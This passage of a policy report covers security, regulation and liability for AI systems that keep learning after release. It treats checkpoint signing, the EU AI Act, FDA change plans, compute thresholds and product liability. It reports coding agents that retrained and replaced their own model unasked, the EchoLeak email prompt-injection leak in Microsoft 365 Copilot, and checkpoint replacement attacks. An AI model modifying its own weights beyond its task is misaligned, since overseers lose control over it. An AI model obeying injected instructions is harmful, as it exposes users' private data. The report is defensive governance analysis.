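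### The update pipeline and permission to write

An attacker who can replace a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) doesn't need to poison the training data, so the attack bypasses every check on that data. Replacing a checkpoint requires a stolen staff password or control of a computer used for training, which is much harder than posting a poisoned web page. The clearest sign of a replacement would be that the weights in use differ from the ones that passed the tests.

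Signed checkpoints make it easy to detect changes to a model file after its release check. Once a version passes the check, software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The computers that run the model recalculate the fingerprint and refuse to load the file unless it matches the signed one. But the signature proves only that nobody has altered the file since the check, so a model trained on poisoned data can still have a valid signature.

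AI agents, as well as outsiders, might change a model without permission. In September 2026, the security firm Irregular reported in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* that coding agents doing routine maintenance sometimes retrained and replaced the model they ran on, although nobody had asked them to.

The operator should therefore decide who may write to each part of the system, and enforce the decision with access controls instead of instructions to the agent. For an office assistant, the permissions might look like this:

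| | One user's memory | Shared memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Read, correct and delete | Suggest a note | Capped feedback only |
| Agent | Add permitted kinds of note | Suggest a note | None |
| Training software | None | Read approved notes | Write a new checkpoint, but not release it |
| Release staff | None | Approve and delete notes | Release a tested checkpoint, but not alter it |

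With this division, an attacker who takes over the agent can't reach the weights, and one who takes over the training software can't put its output into use. The signing key should be on a separate machine that neither the agent nor the training software can reach. This slows down urgent repairs, and at Cursor's pace of about five checkpoints a day, somebody has to be available at night or the release step has to run automatically. Automatic release is reasonable for small updates if the training system can't reach the software that approves them.

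*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* also recommends tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later attempt to alter them. A learning record needs this protection because an intruder who makes a successful change may then try to remove the evidence.

### Theft of memories and learned weights

A thief who copies a learning system gets what its users taught it, in addition to what its developer taught it, which is all a frozen model would contain. For example, an office assistant's memory may contain a year of contacts, deadlines and unannounced decisions, already sorted and summarised, which makes it easier to search than the mailbox they came from.

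An attacker may not have to break into the database to steal data. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a specially written email to expose private data without the user clicking on anything. The more an assistant remembers, the more a flaw like this can expose. Access controls and short retention periods limit the loss, but short retention also makes the assistant forget things its user wanted it to keep.

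Many systems also store embeddings, lists of numbers that let software find notes by meaning. *SMSR* states that attackers can recover the original text from embeddings, even though they look anonymous. Operators should encrypt embeddings the same way they encrypt the notes, and delete both together.

A competitor that stole Composer's weights would gain what the model learned from programmers' work and reactions without having to attract as many programmers itself. A thief may also recover personal facts that the model no longer repeats, like the postcodes in the study by Hu and colleagues. And someone with a private copy can test thousands of attacks on it without being detected, then use the successful ones on the live system.

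Limiting how much data can leave the servers protects large models better than it protects the small adapters added to them. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thief restricted to one gigabyte a day would need 54 days to copy it. At the same rate, the thief could copy a 100-megabyte adapter trained on a company's internal documents in under two and a half hours. Adapters therefore need encryption, with a separate key for each customer.

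Saved checkpoints need the same protection as the live model. An operator who keeps every checkpoint for a year can restore one from before a slow poisoning attack began, but must also guard hundreds of copies, some containing data that users have since asked to delete. A sensible compromise is to keep the fully tested checkpoints offline and delete the others after a month or two.

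## Obtaining legal approval for a system that will change

A company that wants to sell a learning system for hiring or medical diagnosis has to show that the system meets legal requirements, but the evidence describes only one version. The law therefore needs a rule for when a later version requires new approval. Requiring it for every update would mean 144 approvals a month for a system that changes every five hours, while never requiring it would soon extend the original approval to a system that nobody had assessed.

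European product law had a test for changed products before it had rules for AI. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose series on the Act had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, takes the test from the European Commission's guide to product rules. A changed product is new when:

1. its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee;
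2. the kind of hazard has changed or the risk has risen;
3. someone supplies the changed product or puts it into use.

Replacing a forklift's tyre does not make it a new product, but fitting a much stronger engine and keeping the old brakes does, and the maker then has to assess it again. Software updates can count as maintenance if the product still complies afterwards.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

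The EU's AI Act adapts this test for high-risk systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems used in eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education and policing. Coding assistants are not on the list, so these rules would not normally apply to a product like Composer. The Act can still cover a system that learns after release, because the definition of an AI system in *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

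Before release, the provider (roughly, the organisation that develops a system and markets it under its own name) carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, though CERRE notes that providers needn't repeat tests on anything the change did not affect. If another company makes the modification, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Liability for harm is a separate question.

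Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes. *Recital 128* adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at that time, so stating only that the system may adapt to new data should not be enough.

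Suppose a hiring tool's documentation allows monthly retraining as long as accuracy stays between 83% and 87% for every age group. A retrained version that scores 84% for applicants over fifty is within the plan. A version that scores 80% for them is an unplanned change, and because the Act regulates accuracy and bias, it is probably a substantial modification.

CERRE works through a similar case. A retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. Those changes are very likely substantial, because they bring a new purpose, new data and new functions. The harder cases are smaller:

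- the retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones;
- it retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between groups;
- it changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the vendor's own settings page;
- the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

CERRE leaves these open and asks the Commission for lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, like those that already exist for medical software. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. Until providers have such lists, they would be wise to treat replacing the underlying model as a substantial change unless they tested for it in advance. A new model can change every behaviour at once, and a retraining plan usually covers only training the old model on new data.

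Providers also choose how broad the first assessment is, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. A broad assessment takes more work because the provider has to show that the system complies throughout the range of changes it describes, but it avoids repeat assessments later. Providers therefore have an incentive to write a very broad plan with little evidence, and for many systems no outsider will read the plan before release. Among systems in the eight sensitive areas, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can currently require assessment by an outside body. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, does its own assessment, which the authorities can check afterwards.

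An update can also follow its own plan and still cause problems in other systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first provider recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its plan allows, and its accuracy improves. But a score that used to mean "high risk" now describes a different group of patients, so the ward alarms may miss people they would previously have caught. No provider has made a substantial modification. Only the hospital sees all three systems, so it should test them together after each update, even if the supplier's paperwork is in order.

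### Feedback loops and monitoring after release

Under Article 15(4) of the Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. They must also address any such feedback loop with suitable measures.

A hiring tool that wrongly gives low scores to applicants from one college can have the same problem as the assistant that shopped only on Amazon, because the company hires nobody from that college and gets no evidence of the mistake. One remedy is to interview a few applicants whom the tool would have rejected. If the company holds 200 interviews a year, setting aside 5% for this takes only ten. But ten people spread over many colleges will reveal only a large error, so the company may need to collect several years of results or pool them with other employers.

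Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, added Article 4a, which permits this under strict conditions. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data would be inadequate, and it must limit access to the sensitive data and delete it once the bias is corrected. For systems outside the high-risk category, the article specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs.

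Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and to check that it still complies. They must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The original Act would have given them a binding template, but under the amendments the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. A voluntary template sensibly lets a hospital supplier and a recruitment firm measure different things, but it will make it harder for an authority to compare two suppliers of the same kind of product.

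It is also unclear how the Act applies to live trials, such as Cursor's A/B tests. The Act exempts research and testing before release but not "testing in real-world conditions". Article 60 provides a regulated route for such tests of high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. A developer might therefore have to treat a small trial of a new general-purpose model as a full release. This would discourage limited releases that catch faults before they reach all users, so the Commission should clarify how the Act treats such trials.

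### When the EU rules apply

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission must also add equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028 to the separate rules for machinery, which would include the warehouse robots described earlier.

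A high-risk system that a provider lawfully put on the market before the relevant date has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The rule on significant changes is hard to apply to a system that learns. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which is judged against what the provider planned in its initial assessment. A hiring tool released in November 2027 may never have had that assessment. Its provider could argue that nightly learning was always part of the design, so the design has not changed. An authority could reply that the exemption covers only changes the provider assessed, and that this provider assessed nothing. The authority has the better argument, but a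 provider would be unwise to rely on either before a court decides.

### The FDA's change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for authorisation. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022, but the FDA had already accepted such a plan in February 2020, when it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart.

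The FDA's final guidance, from December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications, including whether they will happen automatically and whether every device will receive the same one;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

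The protocol is the most important part of the plan because it sets a test with a pass mark, which an FDA reviewer can assess more easily than a vague promise to "improve accuracy". If an update fails the test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

### A plan for a tool that reads chest X-rays

A hypothetical tool flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, so a radiologist reads those first. When it is approved, it flags 92% of X-rays that show a collapsed lung (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

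The manufacturer plans to retrain it every three months on new X-rays from adult patients and to add two new models of scanner. A version for children, a version that detects pneumonia, or one that works without a radiologist would need a new application. The protocol sets these limits:

| | Limit for each update |
|---|---|
| New training data | At least 20,000 X-rays from five or more hospitals, with no more than 40% from any one |
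| Sensitivity | At least 1,823 of 2,000 confirmed cases found |
| Sensitivity for each scanner model and age group | At least 176 of 200 confirmed cases found |
| Specificity | At least 89% |
| First two weeks | Use in three hospitals, with the old version running alongside |
| Rollback | Within 24 hours if a serious fault appears |

The threshold is 1,823 because the manufacturer wants strong evidence that sensitivity is still above 90%. A tool whose sensitivity had fallen to 90% would find about 1,800 of the 2,000 cases on average, and would reach 1,823 by luck only about 5% of the time. A tool still at 92% would reach it about 93% of the time.

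A smaller test would be much less useful. With 1,000 cases, the same protection against a bad update requires a pass mark of 916, and an unchanged tool would fail three times in ten. But confirmed cases are scarce. If 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, the manufacturer needs about 100,000 X-rays to find 2,000 cases, and doctors have to check the difficult ones. The manufacturer could reuse the same cases every quarter, but this would gradually favour versions that happen to do well on them.

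The limits for separate groups guard against an update that improves average performance but harms a smaller group. If sensitivity for one scanner model fell to 80%, that group would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 176.

The impact assessment might consider a hospital that takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, 200 of them showing a collapsed lung. If sensitivity fell from 92% to 90%, the tool would miss four more cases a year. If specificity fell from 90% to 89%, it would raise 98 more false alarms. The radiologists still read every X-ray, so a missed case usually means a delay, but a few hours can matter with a collapsed lung. The manufacturer has to explain why better performance on new scanners is worth that risk.

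All the limits are relative to the tool that the FDA approved, not to the previous version, so small losses can't add up from one update to the next.

Few manufacturers use such plans so far. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200 entries by July 2025, and probably only a few dozen of them had an authorised plan. The list did not record which devices had one, so counting them meant searching the public summaries. None of the devices was publicly known to keep changing its own model while in use. Manufacturers retrain the model in the laboratory, test the result and release a new frozen version. The X-ray example suggests that this is because a tool that learned every night would have to be tested again each day, and no hospital has 2,000 newly confirmed cases a day to test it on.

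### Thresholds based on computing power

General-purpose models have no single purpose to assess, so lawmakers often use the amount of computing in training as a rough measure of capability. They count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs extra safeguards, if its training used more than 10²⁵ of these operations.

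The Commission also uses the amount of computing to decide when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Its guidelines of July 2025 set the cutoff at one-third of the computing used to train the original, so if the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff is 2 × 10²⁵. If the company can't find out how much computing the original took, it uses one-third of the relevant legal threshold instead. By contrast, the guidelines treat later work by the original developer as part of the same model's life.

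Very few companies that adapt a model will come near this threshold. An update that used 10²² operations would be 1/2,000 of it. A company that made five such updates a day would reach the threshold in about 13 months if an authority added them together, but would never reach it if the authority counted each update separately.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards. A model that starts at 8 × 10²⁵ operations and receives updates of 10²² each would therefore reach the threshold after 2,000 updates, even if the last one made no noticeable difference. This is a bit arbitrary, but it stops a developer from avoiding the law by splitting one long training run into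 pieces.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The law gives no numerical test for "substantially modified", but large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must explain in a public safety framework how they decide. A developer could choose a sensible rule, such as a measured gain in a dangerous skill, or a very lenient one. Because the framework is public, outsiders can read the rule and criticize it.

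The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations now looks too high. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation easier to trust.

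*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification by McCandlish that the count includes reinforcement learning. backslashN thinks this weakens the case for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous training might fit on smaller, unmonitored ones. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. SB 53 may therefore still apply to the company because of those models, but a model below the threshold would not need its own transparency report.

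Lowering the computing threshold keeps it useful only for a while. If better methods let developers reach the same capability each year with a third of the previous year's computing (a hypothetical rate), a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations this year would take about 10²⁵ in just over two years.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that use a different measure, pretraining loss, along with others. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but he also sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. For systems that keep learning, the problem is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so an agent could learn from a year of experience after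 release without any change in its official score.

Notes stored in an agent's memory can make the agent less likely to refuse harmful requests, but they also count as zero under the one-third test, which measures only training compute. The AI Act's test for high-risk systems is better here because it covers any change to the system, though a coding agent isn't normally high-risk.

### Rules for models and rules for companies

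In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning would cause trouble for the two main ways of regulating advanced AI. The first is to regulate models, using their training to identify which ones to cover and requiring tests before release. If each user's copy keeps learning, there will be at least as many models as users, and neither the amount of computing used before release nor the original tests will describe them. A model might pass a test on biological weapons and then gain dangerous knowledge through ordinary work in a pharmaceutical laboratory. Wilf-Townsend suggests that continual learning "could be the nail in the coffin" for rules attached to models.

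An alternative is to regulate companies through rules on their safety procedures, internal reporting and decisions. AI labs are a good target at present because they understand the models and control what the models become. With continual learning, however, a user who knows little about AI may make the most important changes, months after the lab has followed every procedure correctly. In that case, rules about the lab's conduct before release would not cover the period in which the danger arose.

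Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, reach a similar view of model-based rules by a different route. Most of them work at Google DeepMind and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They point out that a system can become more capable while the base model stays the same, in three main ways:

- it can use more computing while answering, for instance by trying many solutions and combining them;
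- someone can build a better system around it, with tools, prompts or several cooperating agents;
- someone can give it restricted assets, such as secret data or specialised equipment.

One technique of the first kind made a model with four billion weights perform as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. Goemans and colleagues also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computing. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could do a narrow task as well as one trained with 10²⁷, while staying under the European and Californian thresholds. That is an extreme result for particular tasks, but the other kinds of gain also take few resources. Once someone publishes a good design for an agent, anybody can copy it.

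They treat continual learning as a further problem that may become prominent later. An agent that writes its own tools arguably belongs in the second group already, because it improves the system around the model by itself, and the developer who tested the model cannot list in advance all the tools it might write.

Goemans and colleagues want layers of governance beyond tests of the model. A company that builds an unusually capable system on someone else's model would run its own tests of that system. Rules for companies would require an extra review, for example when a new set of tools unlocks unexpected abilities. Rules for agents would limit their access and give each an identity. Cloud providers might look for signs of misuse, though privacy law and confidential workloads make that hard.

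One good reply to all this is that the base model still limits what anyone can build on it, and many of the most impressive agents have used the best models available. Goemans and colleagues accept that model tests remain necessary, but answer that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability without the best model.

A second reply is that the alternatives are premature. Rules for companies can turn into box-ticking, licences can protect large firms from competitors, and neither does much about models that people download and run themselves. Goemans and colleagues concede these points and argue only that governments should prepare before model-based rules have clearly failed. This argument is reasonable for research and monitoring, which cost little, but less convincing for new licences.

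Wilf-Townsend's argument about companies is weaker when the company controls the learning. Cursor trains and tests every version of Composer and decides whether to release it, so a rule about Cursor's procedures covers every update. The argument is strong for a personal model that learns on the user's own computer. Wilf-Townsend recognises that much depends on who hosts these models, and suggests that regulators might also restrict how developers let models change. For example, a developer could let a user's copy learn vocabulary and preferences but keep the parts that filter harmful requests on its own servers. No one has shown how to reliably separate what may change from what must stay fixed within a model's weights.

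The evidence so far also supports his concern about weakened safeguards better than his concern about dangerous new skills. Several experiments have measured systems becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests after harmless work. Nobody seems to have shown an ordinary user's copy gaining a seriously dangerous skill in the same way. Regulators should therefore worry first about updates that weaken safeguards, which a rule based only on capability or computing would not cover.

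### Certifying each version or approving the way it changes

An authority could respond to constant change with continuous certification, in which a certificate stays valid only while new test results and monitoring data show that the current version meets the requirements. The alternative is to approve the update process, as the FDA does when it accepts a change plan. The authority examines the maker's rules for collecting data, training, testing and releasing updates, then leaves the maker to apply them.

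Continuous certification suits systems with quick and cheap tests. A coding assistant with five new versions a day, each tested on 936 prompts, needs about 4,700 test answers a day, and software could send the results straight to an authority. The X-ray tool can't be certified this way because each update needs 2,000 confirmed cases. Continuous certification also can't handle 720,000 company models a day, however cheap the test. Automatic renewal also encourages the maker to train for the test, so the authority would have to keep some questions secret and change them often.

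When there are many versions, approving the process works much better than approving each version, but it depends on assumptions that may prove false. OpenAI's safety case for training assumed that the model could not reach the internet, but it could. An approved process may also produce a bad version that its tests don't catch. The approval has to end if the process changes, which is a problem for agents that edit their own learning method. A new method can produce versions that the original reviewers never considered, even if each one passes the old tests.

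For most products, it is better to approve the process and attach conditions that can suspend the approval. The X-ray manufacturer would send the FDA every test result, including failures, and would not release an update that missed a limit. If monitoring showed that the released version's sensitivity had fallen below 90%, or if the monitoring data stopped arriving, the manufacturer would return to the last approved version and stop retraining until a reviewer allowed it to resume. The reviewer would also test randomly chosen versions on X-rays that the manufacturer had never seen.

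This would cost more than the present system, and the added expense would be hardest on small manufacturers. They could save money by updating once a year, because they would have fewer updates to test. Patients would then wait longer for improvements, but that is often acceptable when a tool already works well.

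## Deciding who is responsible for what a system has learned

If one company trains, tests and releases every update, as the X-ray manufacturer does, it can hardly blame anyone else when an update goes wrong. With many learning systems, though, a developer trains the base model, a second company adapts it for an industry, and the customer's daily use changes it again. The customer doesn't know how to test the changed system for bias, and the developer, who does, may never see it.

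### An insurance tool that learns to discriminate

In an example from Wilf-Townsend, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the resulting tool for some time and unintentionally changes it so that it discriminates illegally against clients. Wilf-Townsend leaves open who should be liable. One way to decide is to ask who could have foreseen the harm, who could have prevented it, and who can pay for it.

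The developer probably has the most money and expertise. It could have foreseen the general danger, since researchers have repeatedly found that systems can lose safe behaviour from doing harmless work. But it could hardly have predicted this case, and it may have no access to the agent's copy. It could have limited how copies learn, or supplied a bias test to run after each change. If developers had to pay for everything their customers' copies learned, though, many would probably forbid learning in insurance and medicine, even for careful customers.

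The software company is a better choice. It knows the insurance business and its discrimination rules, and it decided to let the tool learn from agents. It also sees far more cases than any one agent. Suppose the tool recommends refusing 24% of applicants from one ethnic group, but only 10% of other applicants with the same risks. An agent who handles 20 applications a year from that group will see about five refusals instead of two, which looks like bad luck. With 500 such agents, the company will see 2,400 refusals instead of 1,000. However, if the 1,400 people wrongly refused each claimed €5,000, the company would owe €7 million, and a small company would need its own insurance to pay that.

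The agent caused the change in the narrow sense, but it couldn't foresee or detect the change and probably can't pay for it. But Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding users responsible if they intentionally modify a model to do something illegal, although some of these users will be hard to catch or have no money.

Under shared liability, the client could claim the full amount from any of the three without having to work out which of them taught the tool to discriminate. The three would then divide the cost among themselves. But each may leave the checking to the others, and the richest may end up paying for the most careless. Shared liability therefore works best with a clear rule for how the three divide the cost. Ordinarily, the software company should bear most of it, with more falling on the developer if it concealed a known weakness, or on the agent if they ignored a warning.

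### The EU's Product Liability Directive

EU law already has shared liability for defective products, and from 9 December 2026 it will expressly cover software. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), people can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products released on 9 December under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

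The insurance client still couldn't use the Directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not property used only for work or data used for work. If an assistant that learns to tidy files deleted someone's family photos, that person could have a claim, but a company whose database it deleted would not. The introductory recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) add that discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the Directive would not change that.

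The client would have to rely on discrimination law or ordinary fault-based claims. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). That reply is weak in this case because the AI Act sets duties for companies but gives the client no right to damages.

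The Directive does much more for people physically injured by a learning system. Suppose a household robot passes all its tests in January 2027, learns from its owner to carry pans faster, and in June 2028 spills boiling water on a guest. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and Article 7 requires courts to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A warning in the manual that the robot "may learn new habits" wouldn't be enough to make the robot safe in law.

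The manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the robot left the factory, but not if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4, control lasts as long as the manufacturer is able to supply updates, even if it never sends one. Recital 50 specifically applies this exception to defects that arise later through machine-learning algorithms.

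A company could try to end its control by selling a robot that learns entirely on its own and can't receive updates. The guest could answer that the robot was defective from the start because its design let it learn to move dangerously fast. The guest's argument seems better, though no court has yet decided such a case.

Several companies may be liable for the same injury. The maker of a defective model inside the robot can be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer, and so can a company that sells the robot under its own brand. If another company substantially modifies the robot outside the manufacturer's control and then sells it, that company counts as a manufacturer too. The injured person can claim the full amount from any of the liable companies. A hacker's contribution to the injury doesn't reduce the companies' liability, but the injured person's own negligence may.

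Normally, the right to compensation ends ten years after release. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and under recital 40 of the Directive, continuous learning can cause such a modification. But the Directive takes its definition of "substantial" from product safety law where that law has one. If courts apply the AI Act's definition, learning that a high-risk system's provider planned and assessed in advance won't start a new period. A broad learning plan could then spare the provider repeated approvals and let its liability expire sooner.

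### Help with proof, and differences between countries

The guest still has to prove the harm, the defect and the link between them. But once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product is defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply, or if the product lacks a legally required means of logging its operation.

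If the technology is so complex that a claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and the court will then presume it. Under Recital 48, machine learning may be a source of such difficulty, and the claimant needn't explain how an AI system works inside. The manufacturer needs evidence to contest each of these presumptions, so a good learning record may be its best defence.

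Member states have to write these rules into national law by 9 December, and many are late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the October press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Because the Directive doesn't apply directly, people in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

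National laws also differ on whether a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that, given the scientific knowledge of the time, nobody could have discovered the defect. Covington (2025), in a survey updated in August 2026, lists Germany and the Netherlands among the countries that keep this defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. A person harmed by an unforeseeable learned behaviour might therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the manufacturer knew. Now that researchers have published experiments in which stored notes made agents less safe, a company will find it hard to claim that nobody could have discovered this kind of defect.

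### What a learning record should contain

Disclosure helps only if the evidence exists and someone can interpret it. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues at the European Commission considered accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They assumed that the defendant hands over its documents, training data and logs. Even then, they argued, an expert could have great difficulty proving a defect, partly because a system that keeps learning may have changed since the evidence was recorded.

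*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, was an early attempt at documentation that changes with the system. A Reward Report sets out what a system is meant to optimise, whom it affects, how feedback might change its behaviour, and when people should review it. Developers add to the report whenever they change the design or learn something from use. The team filled one in for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

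Such a report would show whether the insurance software company had ever considered discrimination. But people write it at intervals and about the whole system, so it can't explain why the tool refused a particular client on a particular Tuesday. That takes a learning record, a log of what the system learned from, when, and which change followed. For the insurance tool, it might have these fields:

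| Field | What the company records | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Fingerprints of the weights, memory, tools and instructions, and of the version before | Which system made the decision |
| Period of use | When each version started and stopped, and for which agents | Who else it may have harmed |
| Change | The exact note, tool or weight update added | What the system learned |
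| Experience | The cases behind the change, their source and the version that produced them | Where the lesson came from |
| Feedback | Ratings, corrections, reward formula and discarded records | What encouraged the change |
| Method | Training software, settings and random seed | Whether someone can repeat the update |
| Authority | The person or rule that allowed the change, and who could have blocked it | Who could have prevented the harm |
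| Tests and warnings | Results, complaints, and who received them | Who could have foreseen the harm |
| Decision | The client's details, notes and tools used, the tool's output, and what the agent did | Whether the tool or the agent caused the refusal |
| Removal | Deletions and rollbacks, with dates and reasons | Whether anyone tried to repair or hide the fault |

The company also needs to know each applicant's ethnic group, or to have a reasonable substitute such as matched test applications. Otherwise, even a complete record could fail to show discrimination.

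### Tracing one refusal to its cause

Suppose the software company retrained the model on past insurance claims, and the model learned to rely heavily on postcodes. Later, the agent turned down six applications with missing papers, all of which happened to come from the same district. The tool saved a note that applicants who are slow with paperwork are bad risks. A client from that district, where most people belong to one ethnic group, then applied with all her papers in order, and the tool recommended refusing her.

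Investigators can write 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for details suggesting the applicant's ethnic group. They send the pairs to four versions of the tool, with and without the company's retraining, and with and without the agent's notes:

| Version | Refusals, other applicants | Refusals, client's group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's model | 10% | 11% | 1 point |
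| With the company's retraining | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| With the agent's notes | 10% | 13% | 3 points |
| With both | 10% | 24% | 14 points |

By itself, the retraining adds one point to the gap and the notes add two. Together they add 13, so the combination accounts for the other ten:

14 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 10.

With 1,000 pairs, chance could move this figure by about six points either way, so the combination very probably matters, but the gaps of one and two points could be noise. The main cause would have been the original training if the developer's own model had shown a gap of 13 points, or the later learning if the notes had produced the same gap without the company's retraining.

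The investigators can next remove the notes one at a time. If deleting the note about paperwork cuts the gap from 14 points to 3, that note caused most of the gap. They can then use the record to find the six cases the note came from and who allowed the tool to save such notes. If nobody at the software company had tested the tool for discrimination after notes accumulated, that would be strong evidence against the company, even though the agent's work produced the note.

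The figures can also help divide the cost. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each change's effect over the two possible orders. The retraining adds 1 point if it comes before the notes and 11 if it comes after them, so its share is 6. The notes add 2 points if they come first and 12 if they come second, so their share is 7. This is a fair way to divide causation but not necessarily blame, because the agent contributed more by this measure yet had almost no chance to prevent the harm.

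### Replaying a decision on an old checkpoint

These tests depend on replay, which means giving an old version of the system the same case. Replay can show that the version from before the note would have accepted the client. But a language model may answer differently each time, so the investigators should run her case perhaps 100 times on each version. If the old version refused her in 5 runs and the later one in 70, the note probably made the difference. If the figures were 60 and 70, she might well have been refused without the note.

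The replay has to reproduce everything the tool used that day, including its notes, any web pages it read and the answers of other systems. If an outside company supplied the base model and has since withdrawn it, replay may be impossible. Investigators can switch notes on and off fairly easily, but if learning has changed the weights, they have to repeat the training without the suspect cases. As with Composer, they can do this only approximately.

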